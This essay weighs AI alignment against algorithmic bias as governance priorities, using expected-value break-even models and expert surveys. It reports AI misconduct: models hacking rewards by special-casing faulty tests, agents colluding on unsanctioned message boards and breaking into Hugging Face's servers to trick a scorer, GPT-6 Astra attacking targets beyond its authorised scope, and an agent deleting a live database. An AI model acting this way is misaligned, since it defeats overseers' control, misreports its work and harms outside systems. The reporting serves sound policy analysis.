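# AI alignment and AI bias as governance priorities: how pressing each is, and how tractable

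## The two problems and the question of priority

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is very capable and unsupervised. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats different groups, or performs for them, that unjustifiably disadvantages some. Both problems merit policy attention, but governments have limited money, time and expertise to divide between them. Researchers who study the two problems have argued for years over which deserves priority.

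### An agent that cheats on its test

Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests and told them to follow the written task where the two conflicted. In the simplest illustration, the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the function can pass the test only if it classifies 7 as not prime. An honest programmer would fail this test and report the mistake. A model that passed had by definition cheated, for instance by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7.

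GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76 percent of a set of tasks from real multi-file software projects and on 2.9 percent of a comparable set of short programming puzzles. When the researchers replaced a loose instruction with a strict one to stop and point out faulty tests, its cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 percent on a variant of the puzzles with openly contradictory tests. A similar change on the realistic projects reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

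This is small-scale misalignment, in which a system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Researchers call this form reward hacking, because training rewards the model for passing tests and the model gets the reward without doing the work. The tasks are artificial, but the models may not have simply misunderstood them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that models which exploited bugs in the scoring code for its own tasks could also state that users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that, on genuine, solvable problems, nearly every coding model tested tried to find the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems.

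A faked software test does little damage, but alignment researchers worry about the same behaviour in future frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) that have long tasks, access to real systems and little supervision. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Much of the dispute is over how much cases like the faked test reveal about loss of control.

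### A hiring tool that reacts to names

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made up pairs of job applicants for about 6,000 real American job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers told fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each applicant. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, so a consistent gap between the groups can only come from the names.

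GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at large American firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and the results for gender followed a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues count bias in either direction as a failure, since a screener that favours either group does not treat equal applicants equally. However, their claim that the bias reversed over time rests on a single model from 2023.

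The direction of the bias is hard to predict between tools. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another audit of résumé screening, used résumés without names as the baseline. Adding a name that signalled race or gender lowered the score in some models and raised it in others. One model raised its score for a human-resources résumé only when the name was a woman's.

### How two research communities formed

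Bias belongs to the wider field of AI ethics, a research and policy tradition concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and the social effects of deployed AI. Alignment belongs to AI safety, which is concerned with accidents, misuse and loss of control involving capable AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) maps what each field studies. Besides bias, ethics researchers write about environmental costs, automated decisions that people cannot appeal, data collection without consent and the management of workers by algorithm. Besides alignment, safety researchers write about deliberate attacks on models, failures on unfamiliar data and collusion between AI agents. Comparing alignment with bias is therefore narrower than comparing safety with ethics, and a result about one pair may not hold for the other.

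According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to deploy AI systems. Safety began with alignment and drew on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on existential risk, the risk that a far more capable AI could end or permanently cripple humanity. Critics objected to the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with given resources, and with longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today. The field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems. Ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society, and it gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm.

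AI ethics has had two main peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, while AI safety has none of its own, and safety researchers release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. This difference has not helped either group read the other's work.

The disagreement became public in the spring of 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, which Daily Nous (2023) reproduced in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

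The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. They objected to the letter in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but said the signatories had focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Discrimination enters that list only indirectly, which shows how much wider ethics is than bias. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and make builders answerable for what their systems produce. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell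 told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

A one-sentence statement released on 30 May called for mitigating the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. Brauner and Chan, who helped to word the statement and collect signatures, write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the objection they heard most often was that it drew attention away from present harms. This distraction claim holds that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to harms already occurring. The claim is causal, so evidence can in principle count for or against it.

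### What divides the communities

AI ethics is often described as concerned with the near term and AI safety with the long term. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks these labels have become misleading because many experts now expect the critical advances within years rather than decades. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, also object to the labels. They consider "near-term" a poor name for bias and inequality because these problems will persist for the foreseeable future.

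Bristow and colleagues find an underlying disagreement about probability. People in the alignment community generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People in ethics give this a negligible chance in the foreseeable future, or think it impossible. This difference leads to many others, because someone who puts the probability near zero will see money spent on the risk as wasted, and may start to doubt the good faith of those who ask for it.

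Alignment and ethics researchers also differ in their moral values, and would even if they agreed on the probabilities. Alignment research tends to have utilitarian aims, protecting the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research tends to have egalitarian or prioritarian aims, which give special weight to those who carry most of society's burdens. A harm to a small, already disadvantaged group therefore counts for more under the values common in ethics research than under those common in alignment research.

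Safety and ethics researchers also differ over what counts as evidence. Safety researchers often reason from what models can do to what might go wrong, while ethics researchers tend to start from harms people have already suffered. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17. Nearly everyone wanted more evidence of how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence, and researchers with a technical focus valued studies of human subjects less. The survey grouped people by type of research, not by whether they worked on ethics or safety, so the split it found only roughly matches the one between the two fields. It may well understate how deep the split is, because it recruited mainly through a conference that brings the fields together.

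Even two camps are too few to describe the range of views. Bristow and colleagues list questions that divide people in other ways, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models openly. Someone can fear uncontrollable AI and also believe that companies profit from talking about it. Some accelerationists, open-source developers, security specialists and regulators fit neither stereotype, and the political left and right each include people who take loss of control seriously and people who do not. The two communities also agree on a lot. Both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues withhold some of their references to protect individuals, so parts of their account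 are hard to check. But the quarrel seems to involve a minority, since by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification about 95 percent of papers in the two fields do not engage substantively with the other side.

### Where the problems overlap

Both problems can be described as a system optimising a measurable substitute at the expense of the real goal. Developers want correct code but reward a model for passing tests, so the model learns to pass tests. Brauner and Chan give a parallel from medicine, where a health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending on a patient to estimate need. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them even though nobody had designed it to. Brauner and Chan also say that commercial pressure to release systems before anyone has checked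 them properly contributes to both problems.

Developers also use the same methods on both problems. After a language model has learned from a huge body of text, developers post-train it by rewarding some kinds of output and discouraging others, often with the help of a reward model, a second model that learns from people's preferences how to score answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider work on learning human values and preferences perhaps the most striking overlap in the two fields' methods. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training reversed the hiring gap. In their audit, the race and gender gaps moved together from model to model, as one would expect if they shared a mechanism. But they examined finished models, not the training itself, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

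The shared description has limits. Alignment concerns the intentions of developers and users, and a rejected job applicant is neither. If an employer wants to exclude a group, a hiring tool that does so is aligned with the employer's intentions but still biased. A coding agent that cheats all customers equally is misaligned but not biased. Bristow and colleagues also object that "misalignment" is a euphemism when it refers to a biased decision about someone's job, credit or criminal record. The word also leaves out the questions of whose goals the system should serve and what to do when those goals conflict.

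### Three separate questions

People arguing about priority tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: which problem matters more, which is easier to reduce, and what governments should do next.

Which problem matters more depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and who bears it, and people disagree about both the probabilities and the moral values involved. A problem can also be urgent without being the more important of the two. Häggström quotes Hinton as calling the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, while insisting that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

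Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves. It depends on both what engineers can measure and change in a system and what rules and courts can get organisations to do. A technical fix may go unused if no company has a reason to adopt it, and a law may be hard to enforce if nobody can yet detect the behaviour it forbids. Bristow and colleagues assert that social problems are much harder to tackle than technical ones, which would make misalignment the easier of the two. They offer no evidence for this, but they find it odd that alignment researchers doubt developers can fix the supposedly easier technical problem, while ethics researchers believe developers can do something about the harder social one.

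What a government should do next depends on both answers, but also on how neglected each problem is, meaning how little effort it receives relative to its size, and on which legal tools exist. American law recognizes disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on high-risk systems, those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, and deals separately with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Some measures would help with both problems, and Brauner and Chan propose independent audits of AI developers for that reason. A government could consider loss of control the graver danger and still spend its next million on enforcing hiring law, if the money would achieve more there.

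## How the two problems can be ranked

A government deciding where to spend its next million has to compare a known yearly harm from AI bias with an uncertain chance of a much larger harm from misaligned AI. The best-known method for such comparisons comes from effective altruism. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving created it, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours developed the numerical version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

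### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The method splits the value of extra effort into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability" and measures it as the share of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort. It measures neglectedness by counting the people and dollars already at work. The organisation once scored solvability qualitatively, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced the switch to a percentage. *Against neglectedness* writes the factors out as fractions, and their product is the quantity a funder wants to know:

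(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The share of the problem solved appears in one numerator and one denominator, so it cancels, as does the proportional increase in resources.

Neglectedness measures how much an extra dollar would increase spending on a problem, relative to what is already spent. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. An extra $1 million would therefore increase the first by about 0.0003 percent and the second by more than 1 percent. This matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, each doubling of effort solves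 about the same amount of a problem, whether the doubling costs a million dollars or a billion. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives this factor too much weight. A government that can directly estimate what a programme would achieve for its cost doesn't need the factor, since existing spending cancels out of the calculation.

Existing effort on alignment and bias is hard to count because some of it is indirect. A company that trains its model to follow instructions because customers want this is doing some alignment work, and a tribunal that hears discrimination cases reduces bias whether or not an algorithm made the decision. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and allows for everyone else by giving the problem a lower solvability score. Narrowly defined problems also tend to score better than broad ones, so comparing bias in résumé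 screening with the whole of AI safety favours bias as the priority.

Judgements of scale depend on values. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, and its scoring table treats a 0.01 percent reduction in the risk of extinction as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. The table also measures scale by world economic output and the incomes of the poorest 2 billion people. None of these measures captures unequal treatment as such, so discrimination would count only if it harmed people's health or finances. Many ethics researchers would presumably object to these measures. 80,000 Hours concedes that its exchange rates are very sensitive to value judgements and suggests that readers with different values use their own definition of scale. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when one problem scores as at least a hundred times more pressing than the other.

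### A break-even example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Biased systems are certain to cause harm H of 1 unit a year, and the bias programme would cut it by r = 10 percent, preventing 0.1 units a year. A catastrophe from misaligned AI would cause a loss L of 1,000 units and has a yearly probability p. The alignment programme would cut p by s = 1 percent, for instance from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, preventing an expected loss of p × s × L units a year.

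The programmes are equally good when psL = rH, so the break-even probability is

p = rH ÷ (sL) = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000) = 1 percent a year.

The alignment programme does more good on average if p is above the break-even probability. If the programme works only a tenth as well, so that s is 0.1 percent, the break-even probability rises to 10 percent.

| Yearly probability p | Alignment programme, s = 1% | Alignment programme, s = 0.1% | Bias programme |
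|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At p = 2 percent, the expected yearly loss from misalignment is 20 units, twenty times the harm from bias. If s is 1 percent, the alignment programme prevents twice as much expected harm as the bias programme. If s is 0.1 percent, it prevents only a fifth as much, even though the size and likelihood of the catastrophe are the same. The alignment programme prevents more expected harm only if its advantage in expected scale, pL ÷ H, is larger than the bias programme's advantage in tractability, r ÷ s.

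*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that 80,000 Hours' scores span eight orders of magnitude for scale but only four for solvability, and estimates that real problems differ in tractability by two or three orders of magnitude. A difference of that size can outweigh a twentyfold advantage in scale, but not a millionfold one. People who include all future generations in L will therefore care less about tractability than people who count only those alive today, unless they also think p is tiny.

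A problem can also be hard to make progress on and still deserve a large budget. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* gives an example in which person A thinks each additional worker on some risk is ten times as useful as person B does, yet B probably wants about 10,000 times as much total investment. A expects very high returns, but only from the first hundred or so recruits, while B expects a long job in which each recruit makes a small difference. If misalignment is like the risk B describes, a government could be right to spend its next million on bias even though the world still spends far too little on alignment.

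### Objections to ranking by expected value

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate p, as there is for house fires. Suppose three advisers put p at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, and the government has no reason to trust one over another. With s at 1 percent, the average estimate of 3.7 percent puts the alignment programme well ahead, almost entirely because of the 10 percent estimate. Using the middle estimate instead, the two programmes tie.

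Two cautious governments could still rank the programmes differently. One that wants the best worst case will choose the bias programme, which prevents 0.1 units for certain, because the alignment programme might prevent only 0.01. One that wants to avoid the largest possible loss from a wrong choice will choose alignment, because wrongly rejecting it could forgo 0.9 units, while wrongly choosing it would forgo at most 0.09. The ranking can therefore depend on both p and the rule a government uses to deal with uncertainty about p. The value of s is just as uncertain and affects the result just as much.

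Very large losses cause a different problem. If L were a billion units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to one in a hundred million a year, which no evidence could distinguish from zero. Anyone could then win the argument by describing a worse catastrophe. One could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary, and people could get under it by dividing one risk into many small ones. The problem with large losses is decisive against someone who thinks misalignment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster and still wants to put it first, but it has little force against someone who puts the chance at 1 percent a year, since governments build flood defences against rarer events.

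Many ethics researchers favour giving priority to the worst off, and the formula can include this as a weight. If all the harm from bias falls on badly-off people and the government counts harm to them five times over, the break-even probability rises from 1 to 5 percent. But a catastrophe would also hurt badly-off people. If they bore a fifth of the loss, the same weighting would raise L from 1,000 to 1,800 and lower the break-even probability to about 2.8 percent. In this example, the weighting reverses the ranking only if p is between 1 and 2.8 percent.

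Other people would refuse to do this calculation. If job applicants have a right to equal treatment, a government can't excuse a discriminatory hiring tool by pointing to larger expected gains elsewhere. This argument is most convincing when the government itself violates the right. For example, a welfare office with a biased algorithm has to stop using it, whatever the value of p. The argument is less useful for setting budgets, because protecting a right takes inspectors and courts, and the right alone doesn't determine how many. It can also support work on alignment, since people could equally claim a right not to have companies expose them to a deadly risk without their consent.

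Unlike a donor or a person choosing a career, a government also owes people both equal protection under the law and public safety, and it cannot abandon one because the other scores higher. Rights and duties therefore require it to do some minimum of work on both problems, and expected value can only help divide the remaining resources. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar position without appealing to duty. It recommends that large groups spread their work across several problems and ask which way the present allocation should move, instead of looking for a single winner.

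### What an expert panel estimated

Experts have estimated some of the missing probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. It found few earlier surveys that had systematically compared AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

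For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable. For unequal treatment, the comparable harm was "systemic oppression at global scale". They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks.

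The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones was 9 percent with the pragmatic measures and about 17 percent under business as usual. The estimate for unfair discrimination with the measures must have been between 5 and 10 percent, since the panel put every risk at 5 percent or more and only five, none of them discrimination, above 10. With the measures in place, the two risks were therefore within about 4 points of each other, unlike in the invented example, where only misalignment could be catastrophic.

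The comments help explain why discrimination scored so high. One expert expected substantial or severe harm under business as usual and gave catastrophe no weight. Another included the deliberate use of AI against minorities, in immigration enforcement and in decisions about whom to kill in war, and estimated that unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and loans costs over $2 billion a year. Including persecution by states makes the category much larger than biased résumé screening alone.

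Neither risk was among the five with the highest average severity. Those were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information, which all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. But the ranking depends on how Saeri and colleagues divided up the risks. Their definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so part of the alignment problem falls under that category, to which the panel gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe. They also split bias between two categories, one covering unfair discrimination and the other covering systems that work less well for some groups.

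The question closest to a direct ranking asked all respondents to pick, from the 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent. Misalignment and discrimination were again both outside the top five. A risk's rank could change a lot depending on the question. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

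Spread evenly over five years, 17 percent is about 3.7 percent a year and 9 percent is about 1.9 percent. Both annual figures lie between the two break-even points in the invented example, so the alignment programme would rank first if it cut the risk by 1 percent and second if it cut it by 0.1 percent. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, though for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people instead of one million. With L still at 1,000, the bias programme would rank first at probabilities that low, for either value of s. But a catastrophe hundreds of times deadlier would also need a larger L, so the tournament figures don't settle the ranking.

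There is reason to treat the panel's numbers as upper estimates. Its members study AI risk but have no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. Some panel members may also have joined because they were already worried. Of the members whose region is known, 79 percent came from Europe or North America.

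Another problem with comparing alignment and bias is that the experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 100 in unfair discrimination, so the comparison is partly between two groups of specialists, each judging its own subject. The experts also disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

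Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is. The pragmatic measures cut the probability of catastrophe from misalignment by almost half, but the researchers caution against treating this fall as a measure of tractability, because a risk that starts higher has further to fall and some of the measures may already be under way. They also left the measures vague, so different experts may have imagined very different policies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, quotes five remarks on tractability, but none is about discrimination or AI that pursues its own goals. The panel's answers can therefore help in choosing p, but they provide almost no evidence on r or s.

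### Ranking by urgency and by who can act

Some people set priorities without multiplying probabilities by losses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international contributors, sorts risks by urgency and consequence. It puts crime and misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems first because these already do considerable damage. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as too poorly understood to rank alongside them. Discrimination is not one of its five headings.

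The contributors then match the response to the type of harm. They recommend quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. This approach doesn't require estimating p, and a government could use it to act on a risk it ranks as less urgent. However, it doesn't determine how much to spend on each response.

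In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, which discusses AI policy in Africa, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) divide risks by what a government can do about them. They place algorithmic bias among near-term, "relatively tractable" risks that a country can in principle address through its own regulation and by working with companies. They place advanced systems with misaligned goals among long-term risks that need international coordination. They state that neither group matters more than the other.

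Bristow and colleagues, by contrast, expected misalignment to be the easier problem. Both views could be right, since Iluobe and Selvan mean legal tractability and Bristow and colleagues mean technical tractability, though Iluobe and Selvan offer no measurements either. But the African case shows that s depends on who is acting. Most African countries use frontier models without building any, so a regulator in Accra or Nairobi can do something about a biased lending tool but can do very little on its own about how a foreign laboratory trains its next model. A government that hosts such a laboratory could accept the same p and L and reasonably rank the two problems in the opposite order.

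## The case for giving alignment equal or greater attention

Even a government that hosts a frontier laboratory needs a reason to think misalignment is likely and serious enough to compete with harms people already suffer. The usual argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable.
2. Training does not reliably give them the goals and limits their developers intend.
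3. Some failures of capable, misaligned systems would be very large or impossible to reverse.
4. Technical safeguards and public institutions take years to build.
5. Governments therefore have to act before anyone can prove how large the danger is.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Premise 3 combines a forecast about future systems with a judgement about how bad the results would be. The conclusion also depends on how a government weighs acting needlessly against acting too late.

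*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risk is manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. They agree about the present state of the technology and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Those disagreements concern premises 1 and 3. The podcast leans towards technical arguments, so values may matter more in the wider dispute.

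### How fast capability is rising

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. METR uses a looser standard, the length of task that agents complete half the time. Its estimates have reached about 16 hours, though the World Internet Conference reports METR's warning that estimates above that are highly uncertain.

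Judgements about what AI cannot do have gone out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the American research organisation RAND, mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers. Early in 2026, it described frontier models as knowing a lot about security matters but having limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

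Doubts about timelines are still well founded. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, although it might seem that this would soon follow. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give dates in the 2030s. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

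These doubts seriously weaken any argument that depends on a date for human-level AI. They matter less to premise 1, because a system doesn't have to match people at every task to do damage without supervision. Even if progress stopped now, governments would still have to deal with systems as capable as those in the July incident.

### What training produces

Developers often reward a substitute for what they want. Thorstad (2026) gives simple examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also generalise badly to new situations. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting with many keys it started collecting them and ignoring the chests. These systems are too simple to provide much evidence about frontier models, but the incidents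 of 2026 involved some of the most capable models.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work without internet access and hadn't approved any way for agents on different tasks to communicate, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used a message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data.

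The main cause was the same kind of reward hacking as in the faked software tests, on a much larger scale. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they continued for days without improving their scores. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

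Training seems to have made this behaviour worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Evidence that training strengthened a habit the developer didn't want supports premise 2 more directly than the bad behaviour alone would, because a model may cheat simply because training failed to remove an existing habit.

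However, the agents showed no consistent hostility to people. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI had also run the test without many of the protections it uses in public products. In later experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The July incident is therefore much better evidence of what such models may do with weak safeguards than of what customers would see.

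The evidence is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators were unpaid and had about 1,300 transcripts, but they did not assess the safeguards or check OpenAI's report, so the hundredfold figure comes only from OpenAI.

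Other companies' systems have also crossed boundaries. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached and affected outside systems during security tests. The World Internet Conference attributes the access to misconfigured test environments, so these cases are better evidence of poor containment than of unintended goals. The Conference also describes a failure in ordinary use, in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

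The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times. Astra sometimes continued its attacks after testers had told it that anything not listed was off limits. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised that the targets were not real, but it still failed to follow the instructions.

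At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up early, and found it hard to make an agent persist through obstacles without also exceeding its permissions.

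Thorstad's main objection to premise 2 is that the worst examples come from simple systems, while language models understand human morality well. He told GPT-4o, a much older model, to imagine it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects bad generalisation to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied situations.

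The 2026 record weakens both arguments. One agent in the July attack wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but went ahead when another agent told it to. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope and then took it. A model's ability to explain why something is wrong is therefore poor evidence that it won't do it. GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the expectation that more capable models will stay closer to their instructions, though it is only one model and OpenAI has yet to explain the decline.

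### Whether failures would become catastrophic

The best-known argument for catastrophe is that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad's version, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents would then seek power over people, and their power-seeking would grow until humanity had lost all control, which would be an existential catastrophe.

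The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many kinds of agent will pursue power because it is useful for so many goals. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that agents won't necessarily pursue it, because they usually have several goals at once. Money would help him with many things, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent that wants some power also may not want much, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Carlsmith's conclusion requires many kinds of agent to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

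Misalignment alone does not make catastrophe likely. Thorstad points out that a system would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A catastrophic system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that it would disempower humanity to achieve it. He finds no existing example close to this. Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that most goals would make it useful for an agent to keep its options open, and therefore to hold on to power. Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish that AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity either.

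The July incident included a small-scale case of instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents abandoned their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others refused to join, which fits Thorstad's point that agents can have values that compete with the usefulness of power. The agents' reasoning mostly concerned passing a test. The incident makes it more believable than it was before 2026 that AI agents would pursue useful resources, but it is very weak evidence of a lasting drive to control people.

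Thorstad's criticism doesn't rule out a weaker version of premise 3, because a system can do great damage without having power as a goal. Hundreds of agents that were only trying to cheat on a test got into a company's production servers. If similar agents got into the systems of a hospital or an electricity network, their persistence could kill people without any of them intending it.

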